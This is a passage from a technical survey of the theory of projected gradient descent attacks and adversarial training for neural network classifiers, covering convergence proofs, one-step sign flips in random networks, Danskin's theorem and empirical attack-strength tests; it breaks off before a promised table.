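The published proof of the lower bound on the gradient has a gap. It uses a central limit theorem whose error term, as written, is of order d^(7/4)/√m. This is small only if m is well above d^(7/2), or 13 billion neurons for MNIST, so the stated d^(5/2) is not enough. An argument in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) closes the gap by using only the part of each weight vector perpendicular to x. This part is independent of the neuron's slope at x, so the gradient's length follows from a simple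 calculation that hardly restricts the width.

### No saddle points and no wrong turns on the surface

On the sphere, the projection cancels the outward part of each step, so PGD follows the part of the gradient tangent to the sphere. While this part is longer than √η, each step raises the loss by at least order η². The η⁻² in the theorem comes from this bound.

PGD can stall only where the gradient points straight towards x or straight away from it. Such a point might be a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions along the sphere and falls in others. To see why a small budget rules this out, move a short distance t along the sphere from the point, in a unit direction v. The output changes by about

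½t²(vᵀHv − s‖∇f‖/ν)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f, and s is +1 if the gradient of f points outwards and −1 if it points inwards. The term with ν comes from the curvature of the sphere and has the same sign in every direction. A small sphere is strongly curved, so once ν is below ‖∇f‖/‖H‖, this term outweighs the other and the point is a strict maximum or minimum. The argument isn't available for ReLU, whose second derivative is zero on each side of the kink and undefined at it.

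PGD could still get stuck near a point where the loss is lowest on the sphere. At such a point, the gradient of the loss points into the ball, and in a small ball the gradient has nearly the same direction everywhere. Since PGD starts inside the ball, its steps lead away from that point. Deng and colleagues prove that PGD never gets close to it if the gradient directions within the ball differ by no more than an angle slightly below 45 degrees.

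### When the local maximum is the global one

As the budget shrinks, the gradient directions in the ball become more alike. At a local maximum, the gradient of the loss points straight out of the ball, so all local maxima lie in one small patch of the sphere. If there were two, there would have to be another stationary point between them, of a kind that the curvature argument rules out in that patch. So there is only one local maximum, and it is also the global maximum because the gradient never vanishes inside the ball.

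Deng and colleagues state this as a separate theorem with its own unspecified limit on the budget. But it already follows from their bounds and the condition of Dvijotham and colleagues, under which the best attack is unique if the budget ν is below G/(2L). G is the length of the output's gradient at x and is at least a constant. L bounds how fast that gradient changes and is at most of order log m. In a wide enough network, a budget of order 1/(log m)² is below G/(2L), so the main theorem's local maximum is the global one.

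For an input of length √d, the typical output is 0.96 and the gradient has length 0.54, so flipping the prediction typically takes a move of about 1.8 at any network width. But the theorem's budget shrinks towards zero as the width grows. For nearly every input, the theorem therefore guarantees that PGD finds the worst point in a ball where the prediction never changes.

### Experiments on the scale of the inputs

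Attack budgets are often set as a fraction of the input's length, so smaller inputs mean smaller budgets. Deng and colleagues tested whether this makes the attack easier. They first used random networks with two inputs and 16 hidden neurons, and evaluated the loss at 10,000 random points of the ball. With inputs of scale 0.01, the loss had a single local maximum even when the budget was ten times the input scale, and PGD needed only a few steps to escape the worst starting point. With larger inputs, the loss had many local maxima unless the budget was a much smaller fraction of the input scale. Wider networks generally had more regular losses.

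The attack can do little in the easy cases. Ten times 0.01 is a budget of only 0.1, which typically changes the output of such a network by about 0.05. Small inputs help because softplus is nearly linear close to zero. Small inputs would not affect the margin in a ReLU network without biases, because scaling the input and the budget together only rescales the output.

The second experiment used a deeper convolutional network that separates odd from even MNIST digits. It first took 1,000 steps in the wrong direction, towards low loss, to find a bad starting point, then ran PGD from there for 1,000 steps. With inputs of scale 0.1, PGD escaped easily even at a budget of ten times the input scale. At the largest scale, it had difficulty escaping even when the budget was a thousandth of the input scale.

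Deng and colleagues repeated this during adversarial training on 200 images. After a few epochs, escape was still easy at scale 0.1, but after many epochs it was much harder, and larger inputs made the problem worse. They expected PGD to slow down late in training because the gradient of the loss shrinks as the network fits its labels and the weights look less and less Gaussian. Their experiment can't separate these causes, since PGD ran with a fixed step size of 1. Dividing each gradient by its length would fix the problem if shrinking gradients were the only cause, but not if the loss had become more irregular.

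### One gradient step is enough to flip a random network

Other researchers have studied whether an attack can flip the label, rather than whether it reaches a local maximum. Random networks haven't been trained on any labels, so a flip here means that the output changes sign. Daniely and Shacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that gradient descent with many small steps finds such flips in random ReLU networks whose layers get narrower from input to output. Bubeck and colleagues then showed that one step is enough in wide networks with one hidden layer.

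The core argument needs three facts, which Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, set out with explicit constants. With high probability over the weights:

- the output at x is at most a in size;
- the gradient at x has length at least C;
- the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C from x.

Suppose the output is positive and the attack takes one step of length 2a/C directly against the gradient. Throughout the step, the output falls at a rate of at least C − C/3 = 2C/3, so it falls by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3 in total. This is more than a, so the output ends below zero.

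For a wide softplus network with 784 inputs and ‖x‖ = 28, the absolute value of the output is at most 1.88 in 95% of random weight draws, and the gradient has length 0.54. The step is then about 7 long and lowers the output by at least 2.5, provided the gradient changes by no more than 0.18 along it. By a standard random-matrix estimate, the second derivatives at x are no more than about 0.015. If that bound holds along the whole step, the gradient changes by at most about 0.11.

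A step of 7 is a quarter of the length of x, but this fraction shrinks as the number of inputs d grows, because the required step stays the same while ‖x‖ grows like √d. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs and a length of 388 on the same scale, so the step is only 1.8% of its length. Daniely and Mehalel point out that ‖x‖/√d is essentially the smallest possible distance, since even a random linear classifier requires a move of that order.

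Bubeck and colleagues also tested random networks, with 100 draws of the weights and 100 inputs for each draw. Once both the input dimension and the width exceeded 50, a gradient step of moderate size changed the sign of the output in every case. The step size needed stayed about the same as either the dimension or the width grew.

Their estimates also show that the budget in the convergence theorem is conservative. In a wide smooth network, they estimate the second derivatives to be of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, whereas Deng and colleagues allow for log m. With the smaller estimate, the limit G/(2L) grows almost like √d instead of shrinking. If the second derivatives are no larger elsewhere in the ball than at x, the limit in the example with 784 inputs is about 18, which is ten times the typical distance to a flip. Gradient attacks on such a network can therefore find both a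 flip and the global maximum.

### What smoothness changes

The theorem of Bubeck and colleagues holds for smooth activations at any width from a constant up to almost exponential in d, but for ReLU it requires at least order d log² d neurons. The difference comes from bounding how much the gradient changes. A smooth activation has a bounded second derivative, so each neuron's slope changes gradually, which limits the total change. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, so bounding the change requires counting the neurons whose inputs change sign.

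With 784 inputs and ‖x‖ = 28, a step of length 4 in a fixed direction perpendicular to x changes the sign of about 4.5% of the neurons. Their output weights have random signs, so their contributions to the gradient largely cancel. The gradient has length 0.71 and changes by about 0.21. In a network of 10,000 neurons, the change would be 4.5 if all the contributions pointed the same way.

An attack chooses its direction after seeing the weights, so the bound must hold for all directions at once. Bubeck and colleagues prove the bound on a fine grid of points, then show that fewer than 4d neurons change sign between any grid point and its immediate surroundings. That number is negligible only if the network has many more than d neurons, which is why the ReLU theorem requires a wide network.

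*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) later removed the restriction on width. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett et al., 2021) extended the one-step result to deeper ReLU networks of constant depth, provided that no layer is exponentially wider than another.

Convolutional networks took longer because they reuse the same weights across the image, which leaves less randomness to average over. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that small perturbations can flip the output's sign but gave no method of finding them. His proof uses a property of high-dimensional rotations. If a sizeable share of an input's rotated copies gives each sign, then nearly every copy lies close to one with the opposite sign. A theorem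 about PGD must also show that gradient steps find these perturbations. In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel proved that one gradient step of constant length flips the sign of a random convolutional network's output with a probability of at least 95%. Their proof requires constant depth, layers that don't widen too much and an activation with a continuous second derivative. They conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU.

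### Networks that stay close to their random weights

Training may move the weights of very wide networks very little. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, extended the one-step attack to this lazy regime. They scale inputs to length 1 and draw hidden weights with variance 1, so each neuron's weight vector starts with a length of about √d. They define the lazy regime as one in which no weight vector moves further than C₀/√m, where C₀ is a constant.

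Such a move changes each neuron's output by at most C₀/√m. The m output weights have size 1/√m, so the network's output changes by at most C₀. The gradient has length of order √d, so a constant change in the output can't prevent the attack. With high probability over the initial weights, one gradient step of order 1/√d flips the prediction at a given input for every network in the lazy regime simultaneously. The robust error at budgets of about that size is then at least 90% for any data distribution on the unit sphere.

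The theorem doesn't depend on how training chose the weights, so it also applies to adversarial training. Even a perfect inner maximisation couldn't make such a network robust. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may undermine Gao and colleagues' earlier convergence proof for adversarial training, which assumes that a robust network exists close to the initial weights.

The width must lie between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24). For 784 inputs, the lower limit is 8.8 million neurons. If the unspecified constant is 1, the upper limit is only 141, and the theorem applies only when d is at least about 3 million. Experiments at practical sizes still support the theorem. Robust accuracy dropped sharply at budgets of order 1/√d and rose when Wang and colleagues let the weights move further from their starting values.

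### What carries over to robust networks

If a network is robust, at least one of the three facts behind the one-step attack must fail to hold for it. Let D be the largest change in the gradient within distance ν of x. One gradient step of length ν lowers the margin by at least ν(‖∇f(x)‖ − D), so if no allowed point flips the label, the margin at x is larger than this amount.

This inequality can hold when D is small or when D is large. If D is small, the network is nearly linear in the ball and robust because its margin is large compared with its gradient. PGD is then reliable. If D is large, the gradient at x is a poor guide to the rest of the ball, and PGD can miss a flip, as it did on the three-neuron network, where the gradient at x has length 1.41 but changes by 4 across the kink.

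Theorems about random weights can't determine which case adversarial training produces. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, by Vardi and colleagues (2022), points out that properties of random networks may not hold in trained ones. It identifies training itself as a different source of weakness, since for some datasets gradient descent with infinitesimal steps favours non-robust two-layer ReLU networks even though robust ones fit the same data.

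Ordinary training can leave part of the random initialization unchanged. Gradient descent changes each hidden weight vector only along the training inputs, so if these lie in a subspace, the component of each vector orthogonal to it keeps its initial value. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) uses this to prove that trained two-layer networks with a smooth activation are nearly linear in the orthogonal directions, provided that the activation's slope stays above a positive constant. The argument doesn't extend to adversarial training, because PGD moves the training inputs out of the subspace and the weight updates then change the orthogonal components too.

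The leftover weights also explain part of the vulnerability. According to *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023), drawing the initial weights with variance 1/d² instead of 1/d shrinks the gradient's component orthogonal to the data to at most 1/√d. Flipping the predicted class by moving in those directions then takes a perturbation about as long as the input. L2 regularisation, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, has the same effect as starting from smaller weights. Either change removes this particular weakness without adversarial training.

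For adversarially trained networks, the evidence on near-linearity is experimental. The MALT attack of Melamed and colleagues uses a linear approximation at x to choose which wrong classes to target, dividing each class's score gap by the length of the corresponding gradient difference. It then runs 100 steps of APGD against each of the nine most promising classes. On robust published classifiers for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did and on several more. On ImageNet, it was about five times faster than AutoAttack. The gradient at x is therefore still informative about the rest of the ball in these networks, even if an attack needs many more steps to exploit it than in a random network.

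## Carrying the guarantee through training

A convergence bound for PGD applies to one fixed set of weights, but adversarial training keeps changing the weights. For leaky ReLU networks, Mianjy and Arora prove that training eventually makes PGD's attacks fail. They then use Theorem 3.2, their bound on PGD, to conclude that even the best possible attacks rarely succeed by a clear margin.

### The assumption on the data

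Every input has length at most R, and some unit vector v* satisfies y(v* · x) ≥ γ for every example, with a margin γ larger than the budget ν. Moving x by at most ν changes v* · x by at most ν, so every allowed perturbed input still satisfies

y(v* · x′) ≥ γ − ν > 0

The linear classifier v* is therefore right on the whole ball around each input. This is the realisable setting in its simplest form.

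Each outer step of training draws a new example, attacks it, and takes one gradient step on the hidden weights to lower the logistic loss at the perturbed input. The outer step size λ must be at most 1/(mκ²(R + ν)²).

### Alignment against weight growth

Lemma 3.7 adapts the classical convergence proof for the perceptron, an early linear classifier. The proof compares W with a reference matrix V* of Frobenius norm 1, whose row r is v*/√m if neuron r's output weight is positive and −v*/√m if it is negative. It tracks the alignment ⟨W, V*⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries.

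Let pₜ be the wrong-label probability 1/(1 + e^z) at the perturbed input of outer step t. The update adds λpₜ y aᵣσ′(wᵣ · x′)x′ to each weight vector, so the alignment grows by

λpₜ(κ/√m) y(v* · x′) [σ′(w₁ · x′) + … + σ′(wₘ · x′)] ≥ λpₜ ακ√m(γ − ν)

The weights can't grow as fast. Leaky ReLU is also homogeneous in the weights, so one step changes ‖W‖² by 2λpₜzₜ plus the squared length of the step. The product pₜzₜ never exceeds 1, and the limit on λ keeps the squared length below λ. Each step therefore increases ‖W‖² by at most 3λ, and after T steps ‖W‖ is at most ‖W₁‖ + √(3λT), where W₁ is the initial matrix.

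Since V* has norm 1, the alignment can't exceed ‖W‖. Combining the two bounds gives

average of pₜ ≤ [2‖W₁‖ + √(3λT)] / [λακ√m(γ − ν)T]

If pₜ stayed above some ε, the alignment would grow in proportion to T and overtake a norm that grows like √T. At the largest allowed λ, the average is at most ε after

4(R + ν)²(1 + ‖W₁‖γακ√m ε) / [(γ − ν)²α²ε²]

outer steps. Each example is new when the network meets it, so in expectation the bound also describes fresh data, and no separate argument about generalisation is necessary.

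The bound on the alignment depends on the slope α. With ReLU, every neuron may be off at x′, in which case the update is zero and the alignment doesn't grow. The step count grows like 1/α², so small positive slopes require many steps.

### A weak attack satisfies the lemma too

The proof does not depend on how the attack chooses x′, so the lemma holds for PGD, for an attack that returns a random point of the ball, and for one that returns x unchanged. But it bounds the loss only at the points the attack returns. If the attack returns x unchanged, the procedure is ordinary training and the lemma bounds only the loss on clean inputs.

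Mianjy and Arora's experiments on CIFAR-10 show how much robust accuracy can depend on the attack used in training. They trained a deep residual network with PGD at a budget of 8/255 per pixel and tested it with 50 steps and ten restarts. Accuracy was 20.1% after training with two-step PGD, 34.2% with four steps, and 48.9% with either 16 or 32. If the steps were small, two of them may not have reached the edge of the ball. Training with the reflected loss gave almost the same figures, so its benefit for PGD on two digits didn't carry over.

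### From PGD's attacks to the best attacks

Theorem 3.4 combines the lemma with the bound on PGD. Let q be p(z*), the wrong-label probability at the best attack, if a β-effective attack exists, and 0 otherwise. When such an attack exists, z* is negative and q is above ½. Markov's inequality then bounds the β-robust error by twice the average of q.

Theorem 3.2 bounds q by 2p(ẑ) + 4ν²/(ηT_atk), where ẑ is the margin at PGD's point, η is the attack's step size and T_atk is its number of steps. For inputs without a β-effective attack, q is zero and the bound holds trivially. Averaging over inputs gives

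β-robust error ≤ 4 × average of p(ẑ) + 8ν²/(ηT_atk)

Training until the average of p(ẑ) is at most ε/4 makes the first term at most ε. Running at least 8ν²/(ηε) attack steps makes the second term at most ε. The guarantee is therefore 2ε for any β ≥ 2ν(1 − α)κ√m.

The theorem guarantees this for some iterate, in expectation over the training examples, but doesn't identify which one. Because the proof bounds an average over all iterates, the guarantee also holds in expectation for an iterate picked at random.

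### What the guarantee costs

Take R = 1, γ = 0.3, ν = 0.1, α = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, with initial weights small enough that the factor (1 + ‖W₁‖γακ√m ε) is about 1. The theorem then requires

64 × 1.1² / (0.2² × 0.9² × 0.05²) ≈ 956,000

outer steps to bring the β-robust error down to 10%. Each step uses a fresh example, and the total is about 75 times the number of training images of 0 and 1 in MNIST. With α = 0.5 the count is 3.1 million, and with α = 0.01 it is 7.7 billion.

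The inner loop multiplies this cost. With κ = 1/√m, each outer step requires 1.6‖W‖² attack steps in this example. The bound on the norm lets that number rise from 4 at the start to 3.8 million at the end, for a total of 1.8 trillion. Mianjy and Arora's own worst-case formula,

196,608 ν²(R + ν)² / [(γ − ν)⁴α⁴ε⁵]

gives 7.3 trillion, because it leaves room for a larger initial term.

Almost all of this computation is avoidable. One gradient step of length ν flips the label whenever an attack meets the condition on β. Lemma 3.7 also covers this one-step attack, so the β-robust error is at most twice the average of p at the attack's outputs. Bringing that average to 0.05 gives the same 10% guarantee and takes about 60,000 outer steps with one attack step each. This shortcut isn't in Mianjy and Arora's paper, but it follows from their lemma and the one-step bound.

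### The objection that a linear classifier would do

On such data, a perceptron trained on exact attacks needs far less training. It updates its weights only when the best attack makes it misclassify the input, and the same comparison of alignment and norm shows that it makes at most (R + ν)²/(γ − ν)² updates, which is 30 in the example. Picking one of its iterates at random after 303 examples gives an expected robust error of at most 10%, where robust error has its ordinary definition, without a β.

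Mianjy and Arora reply that there were no earlier robustness guarantees for networks on such data, and that even for ordinary training a proof had appeared only in 2018. The reply has some merit, because the loss isn't convex in the hidden weights and it wasn't obvious that training would succeed.

Still, the proof treats the network as an imperfect linear classifier. With equally many positive and negative output weights, the network with reference matrix V* computes a positive multiple of v* · x. The non-linearity only weakens the result, by adding a factor of 1/α² to the step count and requiring the condition on β. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect adversarial training to work on data that require a non-linear classifier.

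### Proofs that take the attack as given

Other proofs allow richer data by keeping a very wide network in the lazy regime, where the weights stay close to their random initial values. For each fixed input, the output is then nearly linear in the weights, so the loss is nearly convex in the weights.

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, use this with a result from online learning, the study of algorithms that face a new loss in every round. Here the attack chooses the loss by choosing the perturbed inputs. Gradient descent does almost as well on average as any fixed set of nearby weights W° would have done on the same inputs, and the loss of W° on them is at most its worst-case loss. Therefore

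lowest loss under the training attack ≤ worst-case loss of W° + ε

The left side of this inequality refers to whatever attack was used in training, and the right side refers to the best attack.

To make the right side small, Gao and colleagues assume that a robust classifier exists in the function space that describes infinitely wide networks near initialisation. Their two-layer theorem requires a smooth activation. The required width depends on how far the weights must move. They give an explicit bound on the width for one activation, the square of ReLU, and it is exponential in the input dimension d. If that bound were exactly (1/ε)ᵈ, the theorem would require about 10¹⁰²⁰ neurons for MNIST's 784 pixels at ε = 0.05.

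Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, replace this assumption with a condition on the distances between training inputs. Let g be the smallest distance between any two inputs after all are scaled to length 1, and let s = g(g − 2ν). If s is positive, they construct a robust ReLU network close to the initial weights. The network sums one low-degree polynomial per training input, each near 1 around its own input and near 0 around the others. The labels may be arbitrary, so the data needn't be linearly separable.

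Their width is polynomial in d and (n/ε)^(1/s), where n is the number of training inputs. This is reasonable when the inputs are well spread. For example, random high-dimensional inputs in their setting lie about 1.22 apart, so with ν = 0.05, n = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, (n/ε)^(1/s) is about 1,300. With g = 0.3, ν = 0.1 and the same n and ε, it is about 10¹⁴³. The result also covers only the loss on the training inputs, which a sum of bumps can fit without generalizing to new ones.

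In *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, Li and Telgarsky do not assume realisability. They allow noisy labels and compare the trained ReLU network with the best possible predictor of any kind. They stop training early, before the weights move too far. In one version of their result, the width is the square root of the number of training examples, so a network trained on a million examples has 1,000 neurons. They tie width to sample size because their bound on the gap between training and test loss grows with width when the perturbation budget is positive.

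Li and Telgarsky's guarantee is for the robust loss, and a near-optimal robust loss doesn't ensure a near-optimal robust error. Suppose two inputs, +1 and −1, have random labels, and an attack can turn either into the other. A predictor that outputs +0.001 on one and −0.001 on the other has almost the lowest possible robust loss, but an attack fools it every time, while a constant prediction is wrong only half the time. Li and Telgarsky fix this by shifting the decision threshold. With the logistic loss and the best threshold, a robust loss within 0.01 of its optimum gives a robust error within 12 percentage points of the lowest possible error.

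| Proof | Attack during training | What it assumes about the data | What becomes small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mianjy and Arora | PGD on the reflected loss | a linear classifier with margin γ > ν | β-robust error on new data |
| Gao and colleagues | any | a robust classifier in the wide-network function space | training loss under the same attack |
| Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues | any | training inputs far apart compared with ν | training loss under the same attack |
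| Li and Telgarsky | the exact best attack | nothing realisable | gap to the lowest possible robust loss on new data |

The 2019 and 2020 theorems allow any attack, although Mianjy and Arora write that they assume access to optimal attacks. The theorems therefore hold for training with PGD, but they then bound only the loss under PGD attacks. On the three-neuron network where PGD first got stuck, the logistic loss is 0.60 at the point PGD finds and 0.84 at the best attack, and neither theorem limits this gap. If PGD came within e of the maximum loss on average, the worst-case training loss would be at most e higher than the bound. Proving such an e would again require a guarantee for PGD on the inner maximization problem.

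Replacing optimal attacks with PGD weakens Li and Telgarsky's proof more. Its optimisation step would then control the loss at the points PGD finds, but its generalisation step concerns the worst-case loss, so the proof can no longer combine them. Li and Telgarsky pose as an open problem whether training with PGD could still guarantee robustness to optimal attacks, and suggest robustness to PGD as a weaker goal if it cannot.

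### An exact attack can still mislead the weight update

Even an attack that always finds the maximum doesn't ensure that each weight update helps. The usual argument that it does rests on Danskin's theorem. Let φ(W) be the highest loss in the ball around x, and g(W, x′) the loss at x′. If the gradient of g with respect to the weights is continuous, then φ changes in a direction D at the rate

max over all best attacks x* of ⟨D, ∇g(W, x*)⟩

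When there is only one best attack, its gradient is the gradient of φ. When there are several, moving along the negative gradient at one of them can raise φ, although Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that this direction lowers φ whenever it isn't zero. For D = −∇g(W, x*), the attack x* contributes −‖∇g(W, x*)‖², which is negative. But φ's rate of change along D is the maximum of the contributions from all best attacks, and another attack's contribution may be positive.

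The corresponding step is valid for a minimum over inputs. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) studies a loss that is minimized over both the input and the weights, so its version of the formula takes the smallest contribution, which can't exceed −‖∇g‖².

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample to the corollary in which the update raises the robust loss at every learning rate. A leaky ReLU network with α = 0.5, which isn't their example, shows the same effect:

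f(x) = σ(4x₂) − σ(6x₁) − σ(−6x₁)

For the input (0, 0.65) with label +1 and budget 0.5, f equals 4x₂ − 3|x₁| throughout the ball. There are therefore two best attacks, (0.3, 0.25) and (−0.3, 0.25), both with margin 0.1.

Suppose the attack returns the attacked point on the right. A weight update with step size 0.25 raises the margin there to 0.141, but the lowest margin on the left falls to 0.093, and the robust loss rises from 0.6444 to 0.6475. A smaller step raises the loss by less and a larger one by more. The loss rises because the two attacked points have a negative inner product, so training on either one lowers the margin at the other.

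The same update can reduce the lowest margin even without an exact tie. If the input is (0.0005, 0.65), the best attack is unique and has margin 0.0985, but after the update the lowest margin is 0.095. Danskin's theorem guarantees progress here for small enough steps, but this step is too long. Near-ties may be common in practice, since Mądry and colleagues found that PGD's end points are far apart but have similar losses.

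Mądry and colleagues also argued that the best attack within only part of the ball still gives a descent direction for that part. In the example, this holds for the right half, where the margins improve while the network gets worse on the left.

Latorre and colleagues propose a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction, that uses several attacks on the same input. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, it searches for the weighted mix of the attacks' gradients that gives the steepest descent. In the example, an equal mix raises both margins to 0.117. On CIFAR-10, the method improved robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. But PGD remained better for networks that combine ReLU with batch normalisation, a standard rescaling of each layer's values. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why.

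A poor attack can also stop training early. Liang and colleagues point out that the gradient at a suboptimal point may be zero even when the robust loss could still fall.

### Why the proof for separable data survives

The example meets Mianjy and Arora's assumptions. The vector v* = (0, 1) separates the data with margin 0.65, above the budget of 0.5, and the step size of 0.25 is just within their limit. So the robust loss can rise during training that their proof covers.

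The proof still holds because it requires only that each update increase the alignment with V*, not that the loss fall at each step. Training on any allowed perturbed input increases the alignment because v* classifies the whole ball correctly. In the example, the alignment grows by 0.043 whichever of the two attacks training uses, and ‖W‖ grows by only 0.0015. After the first update, the left attack is the best one, and training on it brings the lowest margin on both sides to about 0.134.

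Convex optimisation relies on the same idea. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states a version of Danskin's theorem for losses that are convex in the weights. In this version, the gradient at any best attack is a subgradient, the slope of a plane that touches φ and lies below it everywhere. A step along a negative subgradient may raise φ, but a short enough one still moves closer to the minimum. This doesn't hold in general for adversarial training of a network, because the loss isn't convex and there may be no fixed V* that agrees with every attack.

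### Recent theory with exact attacks

Adversarial training can still converge slowly when the inner problem is solved exactly. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study linear logistic regression under ℓ∞ attacks, where the inner problem has a closed form. They assume the data remain separable under attack and allow gradient descent any constant step size. The weights converge in direction to the classifier with the largest robust margin, but the error shrinks only like ln ln t / ln t. They prove that this rate is exact in the limit for a dataset of two points, where the formula gives 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

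They also prove that for every attack budget and every number of steps, there is a dataset on which the robust loss stays a fixed amount above its lowest value, and that the loss rises infinitely often. This doesn't contradict Lemma 3.7, because the lemma's step count depends on γ − ν and its bound holds for an average over iterates. The slow convergence in direction doesn't contradict the lemma either, since the lemma requires only that most attacks fail, not that the margin be as large as possible.

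In *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) analyses models that depend on the input through a single inner product. As in a linear network, an ℓ2 attack can only shift that product, so the inner problem reduces to choosing one number. Differential equations predict the whole learning curve in the high-dimensional limit. For least squares on a single Gaussian class, no constant learning rate guarantees that every step brings the weights closer to the best robust ones, even without label noise. Sabelli ends the analysis the first time the conditions of Danskin's theorem fail.

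*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* studies a network with two ReLU neurons, trained without an attack on two points, −1 and +1. The best decision boundary lies halfway between the points. From almost every initialization that already classifies both points correctly, gradient descent approaches this boundary no faster than 1/ln t.

None of these three analyses includes an iterative attack. Among results for networks with a hidden layer, Mianjy and Arora's theorem is still unusual in covering the whole process, from the first PGD step to the trained network's error, though it applies only to linearly separable data.

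## Testing the inner loop of a trained network

None of the theorems covers the typical case in adversarial training, with ReLU neurons, trained weights and a perturbation budget large enough to flip labels. Anyone with such a network can still test how well PGD attacks it. The test that needs the least computation reuses gradients that PGD has already computed, but it can only show that an attack is bad. An exact solver can determine whether any perturbation within the budget flips a label, but it needs so much computation that it is practical only for small networks.

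### Distance from a stationary point

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) proposed a measure of how far an attack is from finished in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*. Let g be the gradient of the attack's loss at the perturbed input x′. Their first-order criterion is

c(x′) = max over u with ‖u − x‖ ≤ ν of ⟨u − x′, g⟩ = ν‖g‖ − ⟨x′ − x, g⟩

This is the most that the loss could still rise within the ball if it followed its tangent plane at x′. It is never negative, and it is zero if the gradient vanishes or if x′ lies on the surface of the ball exactly in the direction of g from the center. For an ℓ∞ ball, the sum of the absolute values of g's entries replaces ‖g‖.

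A linear loss equals its tangent plane, so c(x′) equals the remaining gap to the maximum. Suppose the attack maximises the negative margin of the linear network with v = (3, 4), for the input (1, 0.5), label +1 and budget 0.5. Then c is 2.5 at the input, 1.25 halfway to the best attack and 0 at the best attack. A loss that is concave in the input lies below its tangent plane, so c is an upper bound on the gap.

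With a hidden layer, the loss is generally not concave, so the bound no longer applies. On the three-neuron network, PGD got stuck at (0.454, 0.646), where the margin is 0.193. The gradient of the negative margin there is (1, −1) and the displacement from the input is (0.354, −0.354), so c = 0.707 − 0.707 = 0. The criterion is also zero at the misclassified point on the other side of the kink, so we can't use it to tell a failed attack from the best one.

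The scale of the loss can also make c small. On the earlier linear network with margin 10, c for the logistic loss is only 0.0005 at the unperturbed input, although the best attack would raise the loss by 2.13. Computing c for the negative margin and dividing it by ν‖∇f(x′)‖ is therefore safer. The result is 1 at the centre of the ball, whatever the size of the weights, and 0 at a stationary point on the surface.

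The criterion c tracked attack strength in experiments by Wang and colleagues. They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with ten-step PGD and sorted the perturbed test images into 20 groups by c, from 0 to 0.1. Accuracy rose and loss fell roughly linearly with c. When they trained networks with different PGD step sizes, the most robust ones had values of c more concentrated near zero, although the loss distributions were almost identical.

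"On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training" measures how far an attack is from a stationary point by c, the largest increase in the linearized loss still available within the allowed perturbation ball. It proves that adversarial training approaches a stationary point of the robust loss, up to an error proportional to the largest c that the attacks leave. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the input throughout the ball. ReLU and leaky ReLU networks can't satisfy this assumption, because the logistic loss is convex in the input on each region where the network is linear. For these networks, a large c shows that PGD stopped too early, but a small c shows only that more steps from the same point won't help.

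### More steps, more starts, another loss

The next test is to strengthen the attack and see whether accuracy falls. The same can be done with the training attack. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Mianjy and Arora varied both the training budget and the number of steps, but always tested at 8/255. Each cell gives the accuracy under attack in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Training budget | 2 steps | 4 steps | 16 steps | 32 steps |
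|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 14.2 (91.3) | 20.7 (90.4) | 21.0 (90.1) | 20.8 (90.1) |
| 4/255 | 17.8 (90.7) | 30.3 (88.7) | 37.6 (86.7) | 37.3 (86.6) |
| 8/255 | 20.1 (90.5) | 34.2 (87.7) | 48.9 (78.4) | 48.9 (77.9) |
| 16/255 | 16.2 (85.9) | 21.5 (86.8) | 48.7 (68.4) | 45.3 (58.5) |

At a training budget of 8/255, going from 2 to 16 steps improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy by 12 points. At the smallest budget, four steps were enough. If the steps were short, the results in the table reflect how far the attack moved as much as how well it searched.

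The levelling off at 48.9% doesn't show that the attack has reached the maximum, because the test also used PGD and may miss the same mistakes.

Restarts help only if enough starting points lead to a mistake. If a single random start finds the flip with probability 1%, ten starts will all miss it 90% of the time, and finding it with 95% probability takes 299 starts. A hundred failed starts are therefore weak evidence that an image is safe.

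Changing the loss can matter more than either, as the jump from 0.3% to 25.6% on MNIST zeros and ones showed. With two classes, dividing each gradient by its length removes this weakness without any drawback. With more classes, the attack should also target each wrong class separately, as BETA and APGD-T do.

### When input gradients mislead

All of these variations follow the input gradient, so they can all fail if training has made the gradient uninformative without removing the misclassified points. Researchers call this gradient masking, or gradient obfuscation.

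*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* reports on a six-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 by reinforcement learning. The network samples a label for each image and receives a reward of 1 if the label is right. Half of the time, a random label replaces the sampled one to encourage exploration. The paper compares this network with an ordinary one and with one that combines reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

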